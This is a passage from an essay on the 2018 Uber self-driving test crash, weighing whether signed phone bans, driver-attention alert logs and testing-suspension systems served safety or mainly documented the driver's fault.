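| Log of attention alerts | Prompts a supervisor to end a drive | Proves that the car warned the driver |

The signed policy is the most one-sided of these because it documents what the driver knew and commits the company to nothing further. After the crash, Uber had its test drivers sign the phone ban separately, which the NTSB considered an improvement. A separate signature may make the rule harder to overlook. It would also have made Vasquez easier to prosecute, and it could not have alerted anyone that she was looking down.

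An alert log can count against the company as well. If a driver ignored 40 alerts in a week and then hit someone, the log would be evidence that the driver had been warned and that the company had a week to act. This gives companies a reason to respond to alerts, but also to keep fewer records.

The best sign that a record serves safety is that it led the company to stop or change its testing before anyone was hurt, for example by cancelling drives, shortening shifts or putting a second person back in the car. If thousands of alerts have never interrupted a test, the company is probably setting its thresholds badly or not acting on the results. After the crash, Uber let any employee request a suspension of testing, and the number of requests and resulting suspensions would have shown whether that system worked.

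A useful alert log shows when the driver looked away, when a supervisor saw the report and what the supervisor did. If only the driver's actions are timed, an investigator can reconstruct the driver's mistakes but not the company's. Drivers should also be able to follow the company's rules. A company that bans phones but messages its drivers during a test creates evidence against them by prompting them to break the rule.

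When a driver misses a hazard, the company should look for causes beyond that driver. After finding 18 phone violations before the crash, Uber should have checked its camera footage regularly. It retrained or dismissed the drivers involved, but during the same period it removed the second person from its cars.
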